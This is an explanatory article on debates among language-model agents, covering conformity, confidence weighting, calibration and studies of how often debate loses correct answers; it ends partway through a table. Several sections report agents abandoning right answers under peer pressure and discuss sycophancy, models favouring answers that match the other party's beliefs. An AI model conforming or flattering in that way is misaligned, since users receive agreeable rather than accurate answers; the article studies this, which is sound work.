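# Conformity and confidence weighting in debates among language models

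## How language models debate, and what conformity and confidence mean

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an agent here is one running instance of a model with its own conversation history. The agents may all be copies of a single model, because a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different tries. Researchers hope that a group whose members check each other's work will be right more often than one member working alone.

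In debates among language models, an agent with the right answer will often give it up after reading that the others disagree. Several schemes try to prevent this by attaching a confidence level to each answer and giving confident answers more weight. This could preserve a correct minority answer, or it could let an overconfident agent decide the outcome.

### The procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed the form of debate that later researchers usually start from. Each agent first answers the question without seeing the other agents' responses. A script then gives each agent the others' full responses, including their reasoning, and tells it to use them as advice and update its answer. This repeats for as many rounds as the experimenter chooses. Du and colleagues found that the agents almost always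 settled on one shared answer. For cases where they don't, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, define the output as the result of a vote over the agents' last answers. Du and colleagues number the first answers as round 1, but round 0 is more convenient because the agents have not yet exchanged anything.

In one test problem from Du and colleagues' paper, Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, 40 people attended, because 40 plus a fifth of 40 is 48. The tempting mistake is to take 20% off 48, which gives 38.4. Suppose that five agents are asked how many people attended, with the options 28, 38, 40 and 58. The agents and their answers are invented.

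| Agent | Round 0 (blind) | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 4 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| 5 | 28 | 38 | 38 |

In round 0, agent 1 divides 48 by 1.2, which is correct. Agents 2 and 3 take 20% off 48, agent 4 adds 20% to it, and agent 5 subtracts 20 people. A majority vote, which takes the most common blind answer without debate, would return 38 with two votes out of five.

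In round 1, each agent reads the other four. Agent 4 follows agent 1's check that 40 plus 20% makes 48, and flips from 58 to 40. A flip is any change in an agent's answer between two rounds. This flip is a beneficial adoption because the agent took a peer's answer and went from wrong to right. Agent 5 swaps one wrong answer for another. In round 2, agent 4 sees that three of its four peers answered 38 and switches to 38, which is a harmful adoption because it went from right to wrong. The final vote is 38, by four to one, and agent 1 is now a correct minority of one. The debate ends with the same answer as the blind vote, and twice as many agents support it even though none has produced a new argument.

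In the two-agent transcript that Du and colleagues print for this problem, the agent that began with 40 correctly explained what was wrong with its peer's solution, but then multiplied 48 by 0.8 and ended at 38.4, the peer's answer. Du and colleagues describe their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suggest that training on instructions and human feedback may be the cause. The agents agreed quickly when the prompt told them to update "based off the opinion of other agents". When it presented those opinions only as additional advice, the debates ran longer and ended in better answers.

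### Why the vote is the baseline

Debate takes more computation than voting. In the example, a vote takes five calls to the model and a debate takes fifteen, the last ten of which have long prompts containing other agents' text. The fair comparison is therefore with a vote by the same agents without seeing each other's answers, and a single agent is too weak a baseline.

Du and colleagues ran that comparison with three agents, two rounds and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from early 2023. On 100 grade-school word problems, a single agent got 77% right, the vote 81% and the debate 85%. Each figure has a margin of about four points, so the gap between vote and debate could be noise. The gap was much larger on arithmetic with six numbers, where the vote got 69.0% and the debate 81.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, a single agent got 63.9% and the debate 71.1%. Du and colleagues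 left out the vote there because, they said, individual responses in their factual tasks are hard to compare. That reason is strange for MMLU, where each answer is one of four letters. The omission matters because debate often does worse than the blind vote, as Zhu and colleagues note.

A theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 explains why a simple vote count is hard to beat. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern statement. If voters choose between two options, and each is independently right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty. Five voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. Below one half the effect reverses, and five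 voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 32% of the time. With four options, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the other options, as those of agents 4 and 5 were in round 0.

Both conditions are doubtful for language models, especially independence. Secret ballots do not guarantee independence because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that do not influence each other can still go wrong together if they have a common cause, such as the same misleading witness. Copies of one model share their training, their parameters and the wording of the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), argues that their agreement may therefore reflect a shared error. Any number of perfectly correlated votes carries the weight of a single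 vote.

The competence condition can also fail on individual questions. A model that solves 77% of word problems may still get the concert question wrong on most tries, because the phrasing pulls every copy towards subtracting 20%. On a question like that, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Debate is designed to give up whatever independence the blind answers had, in the hope that exchanging arguments will make each agent more competent. This may be worthwhile if agents mostly exchange reasons, but if they mostly follow the majority, the group loses that independence and gains nothing in return.

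### Conformity, in people and in models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied whether people follow a majority. He seated one real subject among six to eight confederates and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On twelve of the eighteen trials, called the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line. People who make this comparison alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch (1955) reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that 123 college students accepted the wrong answer in 36.8% of the critical trials. A single ally who gave the right answer cut that rate sharply. *The power of social influence*, a 2023 replication paper, cites a meta-study of 44 strict replications that found an average error rate of 25%. The usual retelling exaggerates how much people conformed. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology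 presents its classic results, stresses that about two thirds of the answers on critical trials were independent and that a notable minority of subjects never gave in.

A language model receives only text and has no embarrassment to avoid, so its conformity has to be defined by behaviour. A model conforms when seeing its peers' answer causes it to flip to that answer. The cause is hard to establish because an agent may also flip through random sampling or because it was told to reconsider. Experimenters can measure these other flips with a no-peer control, in which they ask the agent to reconsider without showing it anyone else's answer. If 30 agents in 100 move to the majority's answer after reading it, and 10 in 100 move to that same answer in the control, then about 20 of the 30 flips are conformity and the other 10 would have happened anyway.

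Lin and colleagues describe a related test by Huang and colleagues that works on a finished debate. It reconstructs which agents read which messages, removes a link, and checks whether the agent would have voted differently without its neighbour's message. If so, the vote counts as derivative, and the method discounts it when estimating how many independent opinions support a consensus. In the invented debate above, the test would presumably mark the final votes of agents 4 and 5 as derivative.

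Conformity in this sense is not always a mistake, since the peers may be right. In Du and colleagues' procedure, every message carries both an answer and the reasoning for it, so when an agent changes its answer, we can't tell whether it was swayed by an argument or by the number of peers who disagreed. Experiments with scripted peers are needed to distinguish complying in public from accepting in private.

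### Two ways to get a confidence number

The simpler way is to ask the agent for its stated confidence, a number it writes alongside its answer. Zhu and colleagues have their agents use a scale from 0 (unsure) to 10 (totally confident). This works with any model, including one available only through a closed commercial service, and adds little computation. But the model generates the number by the same process as the answer it is supposed to assess. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to write high, round scores, that they hedge less than people do, and that their stated confidence can shift with what the other party appears to want. That last tendency is a concern in a debate, where the other agents have just given their views.

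Token-probability confidence is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token, rather than by asking the model how confident it is. If agent 1 must reply with a single option letter and gives the letter for 40 a probability of 0.88, its confidence is 0.88. For an answer of several words, the probabilities of all the tokens must be combined, which creates two problems. Longer answers score lower merely for being longer, and dividing by length reduces this effect without removing it. A model may also spread its probability over several phrasings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and so appear less confident than it is. A variant avoids both problems by showing the model the question with a proposed answer and using the probability it assigns to the word "True". All these methods need access to the model's probabilities, which users of closed services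 may not have.

### Calibration

An agent's stated confidence is useful to a group only if it is related to whether the agent is right. An agent is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives at confidence *p* are correct, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Du and colleagues saw overconfidence when copies of their model disagreed on a question and each copy still reported high confidence in its own answer. If three copies give three different answers at 90% each, at most one is right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed a third.

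The average can also hide the trouble. Here are ten answers from an invented agent.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose an agent answers ten questions, five with 95% confidence and five with 45%. It gets three of the first five right and four of the second five. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is less accurate when it is more confident. The standard measure, expected calibration error, detects this by grouping answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. The gap is 35 points in both bins, so the expected calibration error is also 35 points.

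Calibration also means correcting such scores, usually by fitting a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers. The common maps preserve the order of the scores. Because this agent's order is backwards, the best such a map can do is assign 70% to every answer. Those scores would be well calibrated but useless for weighting. A confidence-weighted vote counts each answer in proportion to some function of its confidence, so if every agent always reports 70%, the result is the same as a majority vote. Lin and colleagues note that an agent that always reports its own overall accuracy satisfies the definition of calibration but gives no indication of which of its answers to trust.

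### Four against one

At the end of round 2 of the concert question, four agents say 38, each with 80% confidence, and Agent 1 says 40 with 95% confidence. If nobody in the group knows the answer, should the group listen to Agent 1?

A vote that adds up the confidences picks 38 by 3.2 to 0.95, and agent 1 could win only if the other four averaged below 24%. Agent 1 should also lose according to probability theory, if we assume that 38 and 40 are the only candidates, that they are equally likely beforehand, and that every stated confidence is calibrated. A confidence of 80% then amounts to odds of 4 to 1, and 95% to odds of 19 to 1. If the opinions are independent, their odds multiply, so the four votes for 38 are worth 256 against agent 1's 19, and 38 is right with a probability of about 93%.

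But agents 4 and 5 only came to 38 after reading the others' answers. If we ignore their votes as repeats, the two remaining votes for 38 have a combined weight of 16 against agent 1's 19, which makes 40 slightly more likely. If agents 2 and 3 are copies that share one mistake, their joint weight falls to 4, and 40 is right with a probability of 83%. If agent 1 instead resembles the agent in the table, which is right 60% of the time when it states 95% confidence, its odds shrink to 1.5 to 1 and it should lose even to a single vote at 80%.

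The same five answers and confidence scores can thus justify either decision. To choose, one would have to know how many of the four agents reached their answer on their own, and how often an agent that reports 95% confidence is right when all the others disagree.

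## Open debates that lose correct answers

In the concert example, agent 4 adopted the right answer in round 1 and gave it up in round 2. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, measured how often real debates gain and lose correct answers when the agents are models of unequal ability.

### Strong and weak models in one group

The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (2024), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Mistral-7B (2023). Each group had three agents, which answered separately, debated for two rounds and then voted. The prompt presented the other agents' answers as "additional advice", the wording that had worked better for Du and colleagues.

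The questions came from three benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and MMLU is the exam benchmark that Du and colleagues also used. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as what a product that doesn't last is known for doing. On its own, GPT-4o-mini got 74.8% right on CommonsenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. Llama got 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral got 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%.

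The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
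| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

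Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The standard errors run from about one point to four, so a drop of one or two points in a single comparison means little. But the group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every benchmark, even though the stronger model had the majority. Three Llama agents together lost about four points, so swapping one of them for Mistral roughly doubled the loss.

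The evidence is weaker for groups led by GPT-4o-mini. Two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent lost 2.2, 2.0 and 0.4 points, which could be noise. Some mixed groups gained accuracy, but one GPT-4o-mini agent with two Llama agents still ended at 68.0% on MMLU. GPT-4o-mini alone got 82.6%, so anyone who knew it was the best model would have done better using only that model.

On GSM8K, three Llama agents ended their debate almost eight points above a single Llama agent, but 3.4 points below their own blind vote.

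*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar losses when pairs drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 looked for mistakes in another model's answers. Pairs that sought a consensus scored close to the average of their members. If one model was much stronger, it gave up correct judgements to reach agreement. Pairs of similar ability did better than either member alone.

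### Counting the flips

Wynn and colleagues found that more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right, and that most agents that began with a wrong answer stayed wrong. In many groups, accuracy kept falling as the debate went on, especially in mixed groups on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Agents that kept a right answer in the first debate round were more likely to drop it in the second.

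Debate can turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, even when the wrong answers are easier to dislodge, if the models start with many more right answers. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of GLM-4.6, a Chinese model from 2025, debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The first vote was right on 152 questions and wrong on 48. Debate overturned 6 of the 152 correct majorities (4%) and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong ones (10%).

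This can't explain all of what Wynn and colleagues found. Three Mistral agents started at 33.6% accuracy on MMLU, so they had about twice as many wrong answers to fix as right ones to lose, yet their accuracy fell to 24.4% after debate.

### Testing for social pressure

Wynn and colleagues suspected that the agents were giving in to their peers, so they checked whether allies made a difference. In groups of three, an agent with the right answer was most likely to switch to a wrong one when neither peer agreed with it, and less likely with each additional ally. Asch's subjects also conformed less when one other person gave the right answer. The size of the effect varied a lot, and on GSM8K Llama dropped right answers far more often than the other two models.

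An agent may abandon a correct answer because of social pressure or because the question is hard. If both peers disagree with a correct answer, the question is probably hard, and the agent may have been lucky to get it right. It might have changed its answer on a second try even without seeing its peers' answers.

In the second test, Wynn and colleagues changed the prompt to tell the agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that their goal was to maximise their payoff. They based this on a finding from political science that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when people are paid for being correct. The new prompt did not make the agents significantly less likely to switch from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

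The prompt was meant to counter sycophancy, the tendency of a model to prefer answers that match the other party's beliefs. Wynn and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may cause sycophancy, but they did not test this directly. The prompt's failure doesn't tell us much about sycophancy either way, partly because the agents read about a payoff but never got one. An agent could also lose a correct answer without being sycophantic. If it is only trying to answer correctly and can't tell which argument is sound, it has good reason to follow two peers who agree with each other.

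### Debating a puzzle one player at a time

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out each player's role from what the players say.

In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel says she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says exactly one of those two is telling the truth. A fourth player, Peter, makes a more complicated statement about the number of knaves and liars. The only consistent answer is that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. An agent can prove this answer to its peers, unlike an answer to the question about the product that doesn't last.

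Each agent first assigned a role to every player and gave a confidence score. The agents then debated one player at a time, saying which peers they agreed with and why. After debating each player, every agent wrote a complete new solution. At the end the group voted on each role, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, broke any ties.

The agents were small commercial models in use in 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google, and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The default team had one strong, one middling and one weak model. Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence, the order in which they discussed the players, the size of the puzzle, and the number of passes through it.

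Here debate helped enormously. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved completely.

| Players in the puzzle | Group before | Group after | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

The first vote did worse than the average agent, presumably because two weaker models often outvoted the strong one when it alone was right. These groups therefore had much to gain from giving weight to minority answers. Model strength mattered more than any debate rule, and a team of three weak agents gained almost nothing from a different order, a second pass or visible confidence.

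Some of the improvement may not come from debate. In a four-player puzzle, each agent wrote at least four more complete solutions after its first, and a single agent given that many attempts might also have improved. The tie-breaking model could also raise the group's score, though not the average agent's.

### Majorities and minorities

Wu and colleagues recorded each agent's position before each round of debate and whether it was correct afterwards. For every model, agents that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up correct 34.4% of the time if they were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% if they were GPT-5-mini, and 3.6% if they were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the default team.

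Stubbornness only partly explains the low rates for wrong majorities. All three agents may have started with the same wrong role, leaving none to argue for the right one. Even when one agent dissented, it may have held the other wrong role.

Wu and colleagues report that agents alone in being right kept their answer more often than agents alone in being wrong corrected theirs. They attribute this to a bias towards the agents' own first answers.

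Such a bias would be enough to produce the asymmetry. Suppose agents in a minority keep their answer 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. Those that start out correct then end up correct 70% of the time, and those that start out wrong end up correct at most 30% of the time, even though the agents can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To show that debate protects correct minorities in particular, a study would have to find that agents keep right answers more often than wrong ones.

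This is consistent with Wynn and colleagues' finding that isolated agents were the most likely to drop a right answer, since an agent can be more likely to give in when it is alone and still hold out most of the time. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate whether answers were correct. When the copies disagreed at first, it reports, wrong arguments from peers swayed the correct agent in 35 to 40% of cases.

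Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority in the puzzles, but of all the changes that Wu and colleagues tracked, this had the strongest positive association with a correct final answer. They also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the agents' arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments finished with the correct answer more than 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were correct less than 55% of the time. This is weaker evidence for rational debate than it seems, because DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution and told to reward arguments that identified real errors. A high rating therefore partly reflected whether the argument pointed to the right answer.

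### What visible confidence changed

Showing agents one another's confidence scores had no clear effect. In a regression over 745 debates, it was associated with a 2.3-point increase in the share of roles the group got right (standard error 1.7 points), which is compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of more than five. Agreement among the agents rose by a similar amount, but this was not statistically significant either. By contrast, debates that began without a clear majority ended 8.5 points more accurate, other things being equal.

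The default team was poorly suited to testing the effect of confidence. Wu and colleagues had classed each model's confidence as high, medium or low by its average score on 100 puzzles. All three members of the default team were in the medium class, so the scores gave them little help in choosing which agent to follow. Results from this team also could not show whether an overconfident weak agent would mislead the others. One of the other teams included weaker, overconfident agents and did worse than the default team, but it also contained different models, so confidence may not be the reason.

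### Newer models

Li and colleagues ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of one model, using both old and recent models. The group lost a correct majority in 253 of them. In the 6,525 debates that used open models the researchers ran themselves, the group lost a correct majority in 251 and corrected a wrong answer in 804, so debate still raised accuracy by 8.5 points across those debates.

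Newer models lose correct majorities less often, but they still lose some. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, revised its answers about as often as Llama-3.1-8B did, but its groups lost 2.15% of their correct majorities, compared with 8.46% for Llama's. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, lost one correct majority in 200 debates. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also lost some. When the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was raised from low to medium, its groups lost fewer correct majorities (33 of 1,491, down from 43 of 1,384) but also repaired fewer wrong ones (49 of 402, down from 78 of 488). *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) found that stronger models flipped less in the first round of debates on maths problems, and that pairs of a stronger and a weaker model fell in between.

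In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) compared debates among three copies of one model with debates in which a different model replaced one of the copies. After one exchange, the replacement added 9.6 points on average in the six pairings where it was the better model, and 0.5 in the three where it was worse.

In a separate test on questions that require several facts, two copies of Gemma-3-12B debated with Qwen-7B, which was about 11 points less accurate. Compared with a debate among three Gemma agents, including Qwen raised the rate of wrong-to-right flips by 9.7 points and the rate of right-to-wrong flips by 9.3, so accuracy hardly changed. Wynn and colleagues found much more harm when Mistral joined two Llama agents, but Mistral trailed Llama by 15 to 42 points, depending on the benchmark, so the harm may grow with the accuracy gap.

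### Influence or second thoughts

Neither Wynn and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran a no-peer control, so they can't tell how many of the answer changes they counted were due to conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) ran one and found that copies of GPT-4o changed more than a third of their answers to disputed questions without seeing a peer's response.

Li and colleagues later compared debate with private revision, in which each agent gets the debate prompt but sees only its own previous answer. Both started from the same blind answers. Across 12 settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when tied votes counted as wrong. When ties instead got the credit that a random choice among the tied answers would earn, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. It also turned fewer correct majorities into wrong ones, though it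 left more ties. Much of debate's advantage in these settings therefore came from agents agreeing and so breaking ties, whether or not the answer they agreed on was right.

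## Five copies of GPT-4o and the sources of changed answers

Li and colleagues compared whole groups with and without debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, by Xiqi Hao, Zengqing Wu and colleagues, makes this comparison for each agent, so readers can trace each changed answer to a source.

Five copies of GPT-4o, the larger counterpart of GPT-4o-mini, each answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the others' answers. Of these blind answers, 75.1% were correct. All five copies gave the same answer on 3,860 questions, and only the other 1,040 went on to a second round. Pairing each of the five agents with each disputed question gives 5,200 agent-question pairs.

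The main runs used temperature 0, at which a model always picks the most probable next token, so five copies with the same prompt should in principle always agree. In practice, the outputs of commercial services vary slightly from run to run. The copies therefore probably disagreed on questions where a small variation was enough to change the model's answer. Many answers to such questions would probably change even without a debate.

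### Three versions of the second answer

Each agent answered its disputed questions again under three conditions, starting from the same blind answer each time. The no-peer control prompt contained the question, the agent's previous answer and a request to reconsider. The answers-only prompt added the four peers' answers, and the full-reasoning prompt also added their arguments. No prompt mentioned a majority or how reliable the peers were, and none included the agent's own earlier reasoning. An agent in the full-reasoning condition therefore read four other agents' arguments but had to work out its own again.

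Hao and colleagues put each pair in a category according to the first condition that moved it.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped in the no-peer control | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held there, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held in both, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 | 32.4% |
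| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

The 960 adoptions are 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that did not change in the control. Without the control, an experimenter would have counted 2,141 adoptions in the answers-only condition. More than half of those came from agents that also changed their answers when they saw no peers.

This way of counting can miss some conformity, because an agent that flips in the control might also have followed its peers. It can also count chance as conformity. An agent that changes its answer 30% of the time will keep it in a single control run 70% of the time, and may then flip by chance when peers are present. The 960 new flips alone would have raised the overall flip rate by 18.5 points, but it rose by only about 10, from 37.0% to 46.9%, when agents saw their peers' answers. At least 447 agents must therefore have flipped in the control but kept their answer when they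 saw their peers' answers, either by chance or because a peer agreed with them.

The control figure also depends heavily on the model. The paper's first version, from June 2026, repeats the experiment on MMLU-Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus.

| Model | Disputed questions | Flips with no peers | Adoption among steady pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
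| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus flipped less often when it saw its peers' answers (47.8%) than when it saw nobody's. Subtracting the control rate from the rate with peers would therefore give a conformity of minus 26 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers limit how much an unstable model's answers vary. The request to reconsider may also imply that the first answer was wrong, and this effect may be stronger when the prompt offers nothing else to consider. If so, a no-peer control measures both a model's random variation and its reaction to being asked twice. Other researchers have used the same control in a panel of models that judge code.

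On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the control rates were 40.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 52.9% for Qwen3-Plus, so a model that is steady on one benchmark may not be on another. GPT-4o's adoption rate stayed between 29% and 34% on four benchmarks. It ranged from 20.8% to 32.6% as the group size varied from 3 to 11 agents, with no consistent trend.

### Which way the answers moved

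Of the 960 adoptions, 349 were beneficial, 295 were harmful and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was 54 right answers, or about one percentage point across 5,200 pairs.

The first version of the paper called the adoptions predominantly harmful and put the harmful share at 63.65%. Adding the 316 wrong-to-wrong moves to the 295 harmful ones gives exactly that share. The revised version counts the two kinds separately and drops the claim. The first version's harmful shares for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (70.6%) and Qwen3-Plus (76.9%) probably include wrong-to-wrong moves too, so they don't show that those models lose more right answers than they gain.

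The next table splits the steady pairs by whether the blind answer was right.

| Blind answer | Steady pairs | Adopted the right answer | Adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,466 | n/a | 295 (20.1%) |
| Wrong | 1,811 | 349 (19.3%) | 316 (17.4%) |

Agents that began with a right answer resisted their peers about 80% of the time, and agents that began with a wrong one about 63% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not establish such a difference with their puzzles. The difference could still arise because agents follow the more popular answer, since an agent with the right answer usually has more peers who agree with it. Hao and colleagues adjusted for peer support and found that, when at least one peer held the right answer, agents still corrected wrong answers more than they adopted them. GPT-4o agents, at least, therefore seem to have some ability to tell a right answer from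 a wrong one.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with four open models and six scripted peers. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 51.5% when all six gave the right answer. Unanimity therefore raised the loss of right answers by 47 points and the correction of wrong ones by 19.

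Part of that gap comes from the baseline. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already the most common. The rates under unanimous peers are much closer, at 62.9% and 51.5%. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder, so its answers to them are harder to correct.

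### One correct peer among four

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, an agent's accuracy depended steeply on how many of its four peers held the right answer.

| Correct peers among four | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct peer added 8 points and a second added another 47. In the invented concert debate, agents 2 to 5 each had one correct peer, and one of the four adopted that peer's answer in round 1, which was a little better than expected from these figures.

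Some of the rise reflects question difficulty, since more peers get easier questions right. But such a large jump from one correct peer to two suggests that having a right answer available helps little until enough peers hold it to compete with the largest wrong group.

Other experiments support this. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models faced seven peers, sometimes including allies who contradicted the wrong answer. Models with at most 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time with no ally, 29.2% with one and 25.2% with two. Their rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers were allies, whereas a single ally was enough to stop many of Asch's subjects from conforming. Models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed only 7.1% of the time with no ally, and each added ally lowered the rate.

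Correct minorities seem to fare worse in larger groups. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a correct minority prevailed over an initial majority that was wrong in 7.87% of cases with three agents and 2.50% with seven, while the share of cases in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.37% to 17.70%. Adding an agent makes it more likely that at least one has the right answer, but an agent with the right answer then has more peers to persuade.

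### Better individuals, the same vote

On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.17% after the no-peer control and 45.87% after full reasoning. The majority vote, which covers all 4,900 questions, was 77.35% accurate in both conditions.

Both results can be true because the size of the majority doesn't affect the result of a vote. Suppose three agents have the right answer, two have a wrong one, and debate persuades the two. Individual accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the group had already voted correctly. If agents mostly join the larger side, debate will often raise individual accuracy in this way but rarely correct the group's answer.

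Full reasoning used 57% more tokens than the control, and this overhead grows with the size of the group. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten copies of small open models, with each copy reading nine peers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each agent correct itself alone, and was no more accurate. If a group were counted as correct whenever at least one agent was correct, its accuracy would be up to 32.3 points higher than that of its vote. No scheme for weighting the agents could have recovered more than this gap, and recovering all of it would have required knowing each time which agent to believe.

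*Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and gave the control the same number of rounds as the debate. Debate beat the first majority vote by about one point in two models and by less in the third. It also produced unanimous wrong answers more often than the control, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would be worse off with debate on those questions, even where its overall accuracy was slightly higher.

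### Empty and mistaken arguments

In a real debate, wrong answers come with arguments. To see what the arguments contribute, Hao and colleagues prepared texts in which a single peer supported a wrong answer to one of 500 questions. Depending on the version, the peer only asserted the answer, added empty reasoning that would fit any question (for example, that the option matches the question's overall direction), or gave a wrong argument specific to the question. One text of the third kind argues that a patient's sinus infection comes from an immune disorder because several neighbouring areas are inflamed and the symptoms have lasted a week.

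The table shows how many points each step added to the rate at which models took the wrong answer.

| Model | Empty reasoning instead of a bare assertion | Specific wrong argument instead of empty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +13.4 | +8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −12.0 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3-Plus | −1.4 | +18.0 |

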